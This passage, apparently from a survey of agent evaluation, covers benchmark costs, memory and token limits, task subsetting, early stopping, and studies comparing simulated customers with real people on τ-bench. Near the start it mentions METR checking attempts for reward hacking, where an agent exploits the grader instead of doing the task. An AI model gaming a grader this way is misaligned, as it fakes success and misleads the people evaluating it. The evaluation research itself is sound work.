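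Fees are only part of the cost. METR makes six attempts at each task and could in theory finish in about a day, but the work takes longer because machines break down, tasks need repairs, and staff check suspicious attempts for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the grader instead of doing the task. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked METR for its cost data, he learned that its headline results are meant to show the best a model can do at any price, so the spending behind them is a poor guide to the minimum cost of the work. Building a benchmark can also cost far more than running it. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the 3,000 hours spent building TheAgentCompany would be worth $150,000, about the cost of 200 runs.

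### The price of one comparison

A run of TheAgentCompany costs $735 at $4.20 a task. By the formula given earlier, reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about 23 runs of each, which cost about $16,900 per agent and $33,800 for the pair. Detecting a 4-point difference takes six runs, or about $4,400, per agent.

Repeating runs to detect small differences between agents is much cheaper on SWE-bench Verified than on TheAgentCompany. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a study of ways to choose benchmark tasks, puts the cost of one run with GPT 5.2 Codex at $225. If that agent's scores vary between runs by the typical 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per agent, which cost about $2,000. Each run is cheaper and less noisy than a run of TheAgentCompany because SWE-bench Verified has 500 fairly short tasks.

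At the other extreme, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two agents on Vending-Bench 2 requires 63 runs of each, by the same formula. At GPT-6 Astra's price, that would cost about $51,000 per agent, compared with about $4,000 for the five runs that Andon Labs uses.

Benchmark runs may not cost less when token prices fall, because longer tasks use more tokens. Suppose each step adds s tokens to an agent's history and the harness resends the whole history every time. After T steps, the model has processed about sT²/2 tokens, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the total. If the price per token halves, the cost still doubles. Discounts for repeated text reduce this increase. If the harness keeps only recent history, as in Vending-Bench, the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

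Data from real agents show slower growth than this worst case. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports the fewest tokens any agent used to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. That number grew with the time a skilled person would need, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task ten times as long therefore needs five to ten times as many tokens, so the price per token has to fall by 80 to 90 percent to keep the total cost the same. AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a minute of human work takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour takes millions and a week takes billions. These figures grow much faster than the fitted power, which is the safer guide.

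Price cuts of that size do happen. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 became 80 percent cheaper after its release. But evaluators mostly want to test the newest models, and benchmark designers keep writing longer tasks. Android Bench became about 2.7 times as expensive to run because Google switched it to fewer but longer tasks.

### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

Evaluators control costs by limiting the resources each attempt can use, and these limits change scores. The clearest experiment on this is Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), which varied the machine while keeping the agent the same.

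Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks and recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each. Every attempt runs in a container, a sealed-off share of a larger machine. An evaluator sets the resources the container is guaranteed and the level of use at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. As many as 6 percent of tasks failed because of such machine errors, and Anthropic's scores did not match the public leaderboard, whose operators let containers temporarily exceed their allowance.

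Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits. From the strictest setting to the unlimited one, machine errors fell from 5.8 to 0.5 percent, and the success rate rose by a statistically significant 6 percentage points.

Most of that gain came from raising memory beyond three times the recommended amount. Between the recommended amount and three times that amount, machine errors fell by 3.7 points while the success rate rose by less than 2, a change within the range of chance. The extra memory prevented spurious crashes, but most of the agents that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Beyond three times the recommended amount, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4. Preventing a crash can add at most one success, so more than half of this gain must have come from attempts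 that would otherwise have failed without crashing. With plenty of memory, the agent could install large software packages or run demanding tests, which made the tasks easier.

One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which needs far less memory. A memory setting can therefore favor one AI model over another, although Anthropic did not publish a case in which it changed the ranking of two models. The effect went in the same direction across Anthropic's own models, and the company did not test other companies' models rigorously.

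A second experiment used ten attempts at each of 227 SWE-bench problems. The score was 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. If these attempts vary as much as the KTH researchers' attempts at SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of that difference is about 1 point, so the gain could be due to chance. However, the score rose with each increase in memory.

Anthropic advises benchmark designers to publish both the guaranteed amount of resources and the shutdown level. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb spikes in use but narrow enough that scores at the two ends differ by no more than chance would explain. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a shutdown level of three times the recommended amount met that standard. Anthropic also suggests doubting any lead of less than 3 points unless both agents had the same setup.

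Agents also meet such obstacles on other benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues ran an automated review of HAL's logs from three of them and found obstacles such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, as Anthropic's crashing agents would have, so the obstacles caused at most that share of the failures.

### Limits on tokens, messages and money

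McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of token limits in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by giving six models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks. They recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best result, so a single long attempt also shows what would have happened under every lower limit.

Raising the limit on SWE-Bench Pro from about 16 million tokens, the top of the usual range, to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, going from 7.3 to 10 million added 1.3 points. FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, gained 11.7 points between 1 and 10 million tokens, but the study used only 12 of its problems, so this is less than one and a half problems per attempt. The usual limits on the two software benchmarks are therefore high enough to capture most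 of what these models can do. A lower limit would miss more, since AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens improved results on both by about 25 percent.

McFadyen and colleagues' scoring is generous, because an attempt counts as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Allowing more than one submission added about 10 points on Terminal-Bench and 14 on SWE-Bench Pro. The method also assumes that an agent would work the same way under a lower limit, but an agent that knew it had few tokens might plan less and submit sooner.

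Token limits lower measured performance most on long tasks, which need the most tokens. About 8 percent of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. One recent model succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human about 40 minutes when its limit was 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about four hours when its limit was 50 million. An evaluator who saw only the 40-minute result could easily have concluded that the model lost track of long tasks, when it had run out of tokens.

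Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, proposes choosing the token limit by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the limit increases, this figure starts high because few attempts succeed, then falls, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. AISI suggests using the lowest point to avoid overspending. That works for a company buying labour but can mislead someone measuring ability. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5 percent of attempts with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. If every attempt uses its full allowance, the agent uses 40 million tokens per success under the low limit and 167 million under the high one. An evaluator who chose the low limit for its lower cost per success would miss most of what the agent can do.

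Evaluators also commonly raise the resource limit until the score levels off, but METR (2026) points out that some scores never do. Evaluators can instead fix a target score and report the resources each agent needs to reach it, though this gives no finite result for an agent that never reaches the target.

The first Vending-Bench limited models to 2,000 messages and its one human player to five hours. The person got through 67 simulated days and was still making sales when time ran out, while o3-mini lasted up to 222 days. The person's final net worth of $844 is therefore not directly comparable with the models' results, and more time might have raised it considerably.

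Backlund and Petersson also varied the memory and money available to GPT-4o mini. Runs with a 60,000-token window did worse than runs with a 10,000-token window. Starting with $100 instead of $500 clearly reduced the number of items sold, because the daily fee left less time to place an order. Removing the fee did not increase sales, and the agent often waited for the next day. Each setting had five runs, and only two ended with a profit under the standard settings. Because outcomes varied so much, the memory result could easily reverse in another five runs.

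The company that hosts a model can also impose limits. Epoch AI ran the same open-weight models through different hosts. Some hosts returned errors when requests came too quickly, and others cut answers off before the advertised length. Epoch AI counted both as failures to show how much the host matters, and scores differed between hosts for every model it tried. For its published scores, it normally reruns failed requests until the errors are gone. An evaluator who doesn't may report a host's capacity problems as a model's mistakes.

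### Reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting, and evaluators often turn it down to save money. In the HAL paper, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, because the 21 include ties.

Even without the ties, 21 out of 36 would be unremarkable, because if extra reasoning were as likely to help as to hurt, at least 21 comparisons would go against it about one time in five. Kapoor and colleagues also made most of the comparisons with single runs. The results show that higher effort brought no dependable gain in these tests, so paying for it was often a waste. They are less informative about current models, since the high setting for Claude allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, compared with the 16,000 per call that McFadyen and colleagues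 allowed.

### Running fewer tasks

The simplest way to save money is to drop tasks that every agent passes or every agent fails. Each of these tasks affects every agent's total equally, so removing them leaves the gaps between totals unchanged, but it does change the percentages. A lead of seven tasks is 4 percentage points on a 175-task benchmark and 10 on a 70-task benchmark, so scores from a reduced benchmark can't be compared with older scores from the full one.

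Ndzomga goes further and keeps only tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents passed. The reasoning comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics used to design exams, in which a question separates candidates best when about half of them get it right. To test the rule, Ndzomga chose tasks without using the results of the agent to be ranked, then compared that agent's rank on those tasks with its rank on the full benchmark. The table gives average rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, alongside results for random subsets of the same size.

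| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks kept | Mid-range tasks | Random, average | Random, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| SWE-bench Verified subset | 50 | 21 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| τ-bench airline | 50 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On Terminal-Bench and GAIA, choosing tasks carefully was hardly better than choosing them at random. Careful selection helped more on small benchmarks, where an unlucky random sample can distort results more. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) likewise cites a finding that random sampling is hard to beat, particularly for new systems.

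The subsets preserved rankings much better than scores. When the agents came from a harness that was not used to choose the tasks, the best selection method for each benchmark still ordered about 90 percent of agent pairs correctly, but predictions of the agents' full scores became much less accurate. Ndzomga therefore advises publishing only ranks from a reduced benchmark.

High rank correlations are easier to get when the agents differ widely, and even at a correlation of 0.95 the top two agents can be swapped. Buyers most need help choosing between agents that are close. In Huang's replay, it took nearly all of SWE-bench Verified's tasks to compare pairs of agents reliably. *Evaluating More with Less* used a fifth of the tasks and cut the cost of a run from $225 to $47. Its method, borrowed from software testing, sorts tasks into categories and picks from each. A fifth of the tasks may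 give a fair estimate of an agent's score, but a random sample of that size would have a standard error about 2.2 times that of the full set.

A 50 percent pass rate can also mean either that half the agents pass a task every time and the other half never do, or that every agent passes it half the time. In the first case the task is excellent for comparing agents, while in the second it adds only noise. Telling the two cases apart requires a second attempt per agent.

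The method also needs full runs from at least five to ten past agents. It failed on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark with only four tasks in the middle range. A much stronger agent may be the first to solve tasks that every earlier agent has failed, so Ndzomga recommends a full run after any large jump in ability. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which selects tasks for agents that operate a computer, also checks its subset on agents left out of the selection. This helps avoid choosing tasks that suit only the agents used to select them, but the subset may still not work for a new agent unlike any already tested.

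### Stopping early and running in parallel

Evaluators can also keep every task but stop repeating each one once its result is clear. This would suit coding agents like Devstral-2, whose result on most tasks never changed between attempts. A crude version would make three attempts at every task, and two more only if the results differ. But this would bias the measured pass rate: for a task that the agent passes 90 percent of the time, it would average 93 percent, because three early successes end the test before a failure can appear.

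AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) describes optstop, a tool that uses a statistical model to allow for such unequal numbers of attempts. It stops testing when an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing, and requires more data when success is very rare. In AISI's tests, it saved between 57 and 97 percent of the planned trials with little effect on scores. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv and colleagues, 2026) reports an 80 percent saving on a leaderboard for models that interpret images. The benchmarks that AISI names, such as the mathematics test MATH, do not involve agents either. The savings also depend on how many trials the evaluator had planned, so a benchmark with only five runs per agent would save little.

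Stopping early is also risky when agents sometimes collapse. The hypothetical business agent described earlier, which collapses in a fifth of its runs, has a one-in-three chance of completing its first five without a collapse, and a rule that stops the test once the estimate looks precise enough could end it there. Checking for significance after every batch and stopping at the first positive result is worse. With five equal batches and the usual 5 percent threshold, two identical agents would appear to differ about 14 percent of the time.

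Running attempts in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce fees. HAL's team cut an evaluation from weeks to hours by spreading attempts over hundreds of virtual machines. A single Vending-Bench run can't be split up, because each day's stock depends on the day before. But all five runs can start together and finish within ten hours, instead of taking up to 50 one after another. Sending many requests at once can trigger the hosting company's rate limits, so Kapoor and colleagues warn that HAL's timing data may not reflect how long an agent takes in ordinary use.

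## Studies that compare simulated customers with real people

Simulated customers also save the time and money needed to recruit people to talk to every agent. In 2026, two research groups replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people and measured how much the scores changed.

### How a simulated customer works

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, includes the full hidden prompt for the model that plays the customer. Its general instructions are to write one message at a time, give information only when the agent asks for it, and never invent facts. A scenario then gives the customer's reason for calling, what they know and don't know, and how they should respond to the agent's offers. In one scenario, Sophia Silva wants to book the same flight she had on May 10, with a second passenger, but doesn't know the flight number. She will pay up to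 $500 and will drop the second passenger only if the price is higher.

The model playing the customer sends a stop signal once the customer's goal is met. It uses other signals to mark a transfer to a human agent or a situation that the scenario doesn't cover. Simulating the customer with GPT-4.1 costs about six cents per conversation.

The model can play the part badly in several ways:

- It may reveal too much, such as an order number that the agent should have had to ask for.
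- It may invent facts, such as a payment method that isn't in the scenario.
- It may end the conversation early. In one retail task, the customer confirmed a change to an order and sent the stop signal in the same message, so the agent never got to make the change.
- It may be too agreeable. One airline customer had instructions to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable, but went along with the agent's offer to look for another.

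Barres and colleagues had two people check each of 100 airline and 50 retail conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. The simulated customer made an error in 47 percent of the airline conversations and 40 percent of the retail ones. These errors made it impossible for the agent to succeed in 13 percent of the airline conversations and 12 percent of the retail ones, so a perfect agent would have scored 87 and 88 percent. The most common errors broke the rules of the conversation, for example by mixing a message with a tool call, and usually did no harm. Most of the serious failures happened because the customer ended the conversation early or forgot instructions.

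These counts measure how well the model followed its instructions. A simulated customer can follow every instruction and still behave in a way that few people would, and detecting this requires comparing its behavior with that of real people.

### Shoppers in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested how much the choice of customer model affects an agent's success rate. GPT-4o was always the agent, and each customer model went through τ-bench's 115 retail tasks three times. The agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 9-point gap between the lowest and highest rates is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The agent may have done best with Claude Sonnet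 4.5 because that model is a more capable customer or because it saw the tasks in training, but Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. Participants in the other countries were all aged 18 to 34. Each of the nine groups had about 40 people, except for AAVE speakers aged 55 or older, who numbered only 22. Each participant received written instructions for four tasks, then typed messages to the GPT-4o agent. τ-bench's usual program graded the results.

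The study used 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty. Seshadri and colleagues set the levels by having GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times on each retail task. They then picked three tasks that it never solved, three that it solved once, and so on up to three that it solved all five times. This selection fixed the simulated success rate at 50 percent.

With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time overall, but the simulated success rates were further off for some groups of tasks, too low for some and too high for others. The agent succeeded in 30.8 percent of conversations with people on tasks it never solved with a simulated customer, and in only 39.0 percent on tasks it solved three times out of five in simulation.

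The gap on the hardest tasks comes partly from how the researchers chose them. An agent can fail a task five times in a row through bad luck. If the chances of success were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the agent would still succeed about one time in seven in new simulated runs of the tasks it had failed all five times. That would account for nearly half of the 31-point gap. The same correction lowers the expected rate at the 60 percent level only to 57 percent, so most of the overstatement there remains. However, each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could change its result considerably.

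Seshadri and colleagues summarize these gaps with a calibration error. They take the absolute difference between the success rates with people and with simulated customers at each level, then average these differences, weighting each level by its number of human conversations.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
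| US, Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 points |
| US, Standard American English, 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| US, AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 points |
| US, AAVE, 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Each group had about 27 conversations per level, so even a perfect simulator would show an error of roughly 7 points by chance. Small differences between rows therefore mean little.

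The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English, almost the same as in simulation, but 39.4 percent of the time with AAVE speakers. The gap remained statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. We can't conclude from the study that dialect itself caused the gap, because the two groups also differed by race. One clue is that the agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0 percent of tasks with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2 percent with speakers of Standard American English. Differences between countries were not significant.

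Conversations with people and with simulated customers were about the same length, but simulated customers asked questions in 18.8 percent of their messages and people in 9.8 percent. Simulated customers also used polite phrases about twice as often. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind to decide who was at fault. They blamed the customer alone for 62 percent of the failures with people and 40 percent of those with simulated customers. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would see many mistakes by the agent and too few of the misunderstandings that arise with people.

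### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used a newer agent, GPT-5.2, and all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. They recruited 451 adults in the United States and collected three conversations per task, each from a separate batch of participants. After each conversation, participants answered a survey about whether the agent had completed the task and what it was like to deal with. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks with the same agent.

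Zhou and colleagues combined their results in the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behavior:

- communication style, such as politeness and the length of messages
- how much information the customer gives, and how early
- how the customer asks questions and expresses doubt
- how the customer reacts to trouble, for example with anger or a change of plan

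Each of these scores is an average over several traits. If M is a trait's value for the simulator and H its value for people, the score for that trait is

100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages and people were polite in 15.3 percent of theirs, so GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness. It scores 7 for short messages, because 1.0 percent of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 percent of people's. The fifth part of the index is 100 minus a calibration error like the one in Seshadri and colleagues' study. The sixth measures how closely a model's survey answers match those of the person who had the conversation.

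| Customer | Style | Information | Questions | Reaction | Outcomes | Survey | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 66.1 | 73.9 | 62.1 |
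| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

The human score comes from comparing batches of participants with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators. More capable models were often no better at playing a customer. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

A simulated customer with a high index doesn't necessarily produce realistic success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks near the bottom, but the agent's results with it matched those with real customers as closely as results from two batches of real customers matched each other. GPT-5.1 behaves much more like a person, but its calibration error is twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An evaluator who only needs a realistic success rate should look at the outcome score alone.

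The formula also penalizes small differences in rare behavior. In one comparison, people asked for clarification in 0.8 percent of their messages, and GPT-5-mini scored zero for the trait because it never did, although so small a difference can hardly matter to an agent. The measure of reactions is rough too, because it counts angry words and changes of plan in all messages, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

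The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favorable one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" for agents. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed only those and later couldn't identify the order, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave its details in full sentences, confirmed the return and named its preferred refund method within three turns.

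That example makes the explanation plausible, but the study doesn't show how much of the 14-point gap comes from cooperative behavior. People may also have failed more often because they overlooked part of their instructions. Four models trained specifically for role-play or human-like behavior produced lower success rates than people did, and Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following complex instructions. A lower score therefore doesn't show that a simulated customer is realistic.

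### The database check and people's ratings

Participants rated the agent as successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check, which depends mainly on the final database. They rated it as unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of the conversations that passed. Cramér's V between the success ratings and the check's results was 0.17, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Ratings of efficiency and overall quality were nearly the same whether or not the conversation passed.

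Customers can't see the database, so someone whose refund went to the wrong card may leave satisfied. A correct refusal may also leave a customer dissatisfied, and 81 percent of the conversations that participants marked as blocked by company policy passed the check. Errors in the answer key, which Cuadron and colleagues found in nearly half of the airline tasks, probably further weaken the link between customer satisfaction and passing the check.

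*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study at Amazon, found much the same with people who only read the conversations. Three people rated 150 τ²-bench conversations without knowing the grades. The agent had failed the task in 57.5 percent of the conversations they found satisfying, almost exactly the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3 percent). A company that cares about both correct records and satisfied customers has to measure them separately.

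Language models are not a good substitute for the survey either. On a three-point scale, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.1 points higher than the participants did, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete.

### Why the studies differ on the direction of the bias

Zhou and colleagues found that most simulated customers raise an agent's score, while Seshadri and colleagues found that they lower it on the hardest tasks. Overall, however, both studies found higher average scores with simulated customers. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the average was 50 percent with simulated customers and 45.2 percent with Americans.

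The mix of tasks explains some of the difference. The agent failed every simulated run on a sixth of Seshadri and colleagues' tasks, so its success rate on those tasks could only be the same or higher with real people. Such tasks carry less weight in the full retail set, which is easier and has a simulated success rate of about 68 percent.

The choice of participants also affects the size of the gap. About half of the Americans in Seshadri and colleagues' study were AAVE speakers, whereas 12 percent of Zhou and colleagues' participants were Black. Reweighting the Americans in the first study so that AAVE speakers make up 12 percent would raise the agent's success rate from 45 to about 49 percent and nearly eliminate the overall gap. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to screen out participants who played their part carelessly, which probably raised the human success rate, so their gap might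 have been larger without the screening.

The choice of model to simulate the customer may matter most. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o in their comparison with people, and it had one of the smaller calibration errors in Zhou and colleagues' study. On the full retail set, the agent scored 8 points higher when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer than when GPT-4o did. That difference is larger than the 5-point gap between the agent's scores with GPT-4o and with the American participants. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every simulated score would therefore not correct the bias.

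### Do rankings of agents survive?

If a simulated customer raised every agent's score by the same number of points, the ranking would stay the same. Neither human study can test whether it does, because each had people talk to only one agent. The ranking could easily change if some agents are better with difficult customers. For instance, an agent that is good at asking for missing details has little advantage when the customer volunteers them.

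Bodhwani and colleagues tested rankings on a larger scale, with 25 agents built from 14 models. Many companies choose between agents by having a simulated customer talk to each one and a language model rate the transcripts. To check whether this method ranks agents correctly, Bodhwani and colleagues compared the ratings with τ²-bench's own grades. The rank correlation was 0.94 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer and 0.93 with GPT-5.4. But the ratings and the grades came from the same simulated conversations, so if simulated customers make certain agents look better than they are, both rankings would contain the same error and still agree.

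The correlation is also high partly because the agents varied so much in ability. When two agents' success rates were within 10 points of each other, the rating model ranked the worse one higher 31 percent of the time. The confidence interval runs from 12 to 50 percent, so the model may do no better than chance on close pairs. More than half of the pairs among the stronger agents were this close.

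Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, used 351 real sessions instead of scripted tasks. In these sessions, people had worked with agents on web apps, games and other projects. Six simulators then replayed the users' side with new agents. The simulator from an earlier project, SimulatorArena, came closest to a reference ranking of the agents, but another simulator, which used a detailed profile of each user, behaved most like the original people. Simulators therefore need separate tests of how closely they resemble people and how accurately they rank agents.

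Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also planted ten faults in simulated users to test whether existing quality checks would detect them. Three published sets of checks each detected only five or six. All three missed favoritism, in which the user excused a particular agent's errors and accepted its imperfect work, although this changed the agents' scores and ranks. The researchers' own checks detected all ten faults, but they designed these checks after seeing what the others missed. One of the published sets came from *VISTA* (2026), a simulation toolkit whose developers also had two graduate students rate conversations for human-likeness, coherence and consistency with the user's goal. Such ratings can miss faults like favoritism, because a simulated user can sound natural while approving broken work.

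The direct test would be to have people talk to two or more agents about the same tasks. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two agents would take about 1,450 conversations with each, by the formula given earlier. That is nearly three times as many as Zhou, Sun and colleagues collected in total, though pairing the results by task would reduce the number. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend a design that needs fewer human conversations, in which simulated customers compare all the agents and people then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the order holds. This could reveal a large reversal, but it would not establish the order of agents that are nearly equal.

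### Attempts to build better customers

The easiest fix is to rewrite the prompt, but improving one behavior can make others worse. Zhou, Sun and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from people's 6 percent. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points.

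When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to use polite phrases sparingly, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. With the new prompt, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the results are sensitive to the prompt. Chance could explain all of these moves. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, five new runs with the old prompt would also move about 11 tasks.

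They also gave the simulated customer a name and city from each country, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria, so adding these details does not reliably reduce the error.

Barres and colleagues used software to constrain the simulated customer. In τ²-bench's telephone support tasks, the customer has a simulated phone with 30 functions, such as reading the status bar or reseating the SIM card. If the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the model playing the customer has to check the phone and report what it shows, so it has less room to invent an answer. The customer made errors in 16 percent of 50 conversations, well below the rates for retail and airline tasks. Serious errors occurred in 6 percent, compared with 12 or 13 percent in those tasks, but 6 percent is only three conversations, so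 the difference could be chance. In all eight errors, the customer signaled a transfer to a human before the agent had made it.

This approach suits problems that a customer can inspect on a device, and Barres and colleagues had not yet extended it to retail or airline tasks. It also makes simulated customers follow instructions more closely, but that does not necessarily make them behave more like real people. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, real customers caused a larger share of the failures than simulated customers did.

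*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) makes simulated customers harder to deal with. They request services that don't exist, wander off the subject, become impatient or send incomplete messages, but eventually supply everything the agent needs. Leading agents did significantly worse and invented more facts with these customers on τ-bench and on MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues about travel and other bookings. Such a test can expose weaknesses that tests with cooperative customers would miss. But to predict an agent's success rate in a real shop, the simulated customers would have to be difficult about as often as real ones.

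*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) based its simulated customers on records of real behavior. The model playing the customer was guided by 7,275 behavioral profiles, extracted from more than 14,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with AI models. In a test on 600 conversations, the profiles raised the rate at which simulated behavior matched real users' behavior from 24.2 to 45.3 percent. On τ-bench, with six different models as the customer, they lowered agents' success by an average of 3.2 to 3.5 percent. Zhu and colleagues also found that models exaggerate handwritten directions about how to behave, to greatly varying degrees, which may be why Zhou, Sun and colleagues' prompt backfired.

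Even with a profile, more than half of the behavior did not match. People chatting with a general assistant may also write differently from customers who want a refund, so real customer service conversations would be a better source.

### Paid participants and real customers

Both human studies paid people to act out a script. The participants did not own the air purifier and lost nothing if the refund failed. A real customer might argue longer, give up sooner, or learn only from a bank statement that the refund had failed. Participants in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study could also see some of the agent's intermediate reasoning and tool use, which a shop would normally hide.

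The script is also a problem because τ-bench grades the agent against it. If the script asks for a red suitcase and the participant accepts a blue one, the agent fails, although a real customer who did the same might have changed their mind. Some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues blame on people may therefore have occurred because participants departed from the script, which real customers don't have. In that case, the success rates with human participants are too low, and simulated customers inflate scores by less than the comparisons suggest.

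Recorded sessions like those of Zhou, Hsu and colleagues come from people with goals of their own, but the original user can't respond when a new agent does something different, so a simulator has to take over. A company with a live support service could study customers who have their own goals and can still respond. It could randomly assign them to two agents and count how many of each agent's customers return with the same complaint. It could then check whether the agent that did better with simulated customers also did better with real ones.

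## Simulated colleagues and suppliers: error checks and real businesses

Office and business benchmarks also rely on simulated people. In TheAgentCompany, a simulated colleague usually has a fact that the agent needs to ask for. In Vending-Bench, simulated suppliers set the prices that largely determine how much money the agent makes.

### The colleagues in TheAgentCompany

Xu and colleagues created 17 simulated coworkers with Sotopia, a platform that lets language models play characters. David Wong, for example, is the finance director and handles planning, budgets and reporting. The researchers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet to play all 17 and to grade the work because it did best at both jobs in early trials. Most exchanges take a few hundred tokens and cost no more than 2.4 cents each.

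Some tasks need a single answer from a colleague, and others need a longer conversation. In one task, the agent has to persuade a colleague to cut an equipment request that exceeds the department's budget. In another, it has to arrange a meeting between Emily Zhou, who is free on Wednesday and Thursday, and Liu Qiang, who is free only on Thursday. Both accept Thursday at 10:30.

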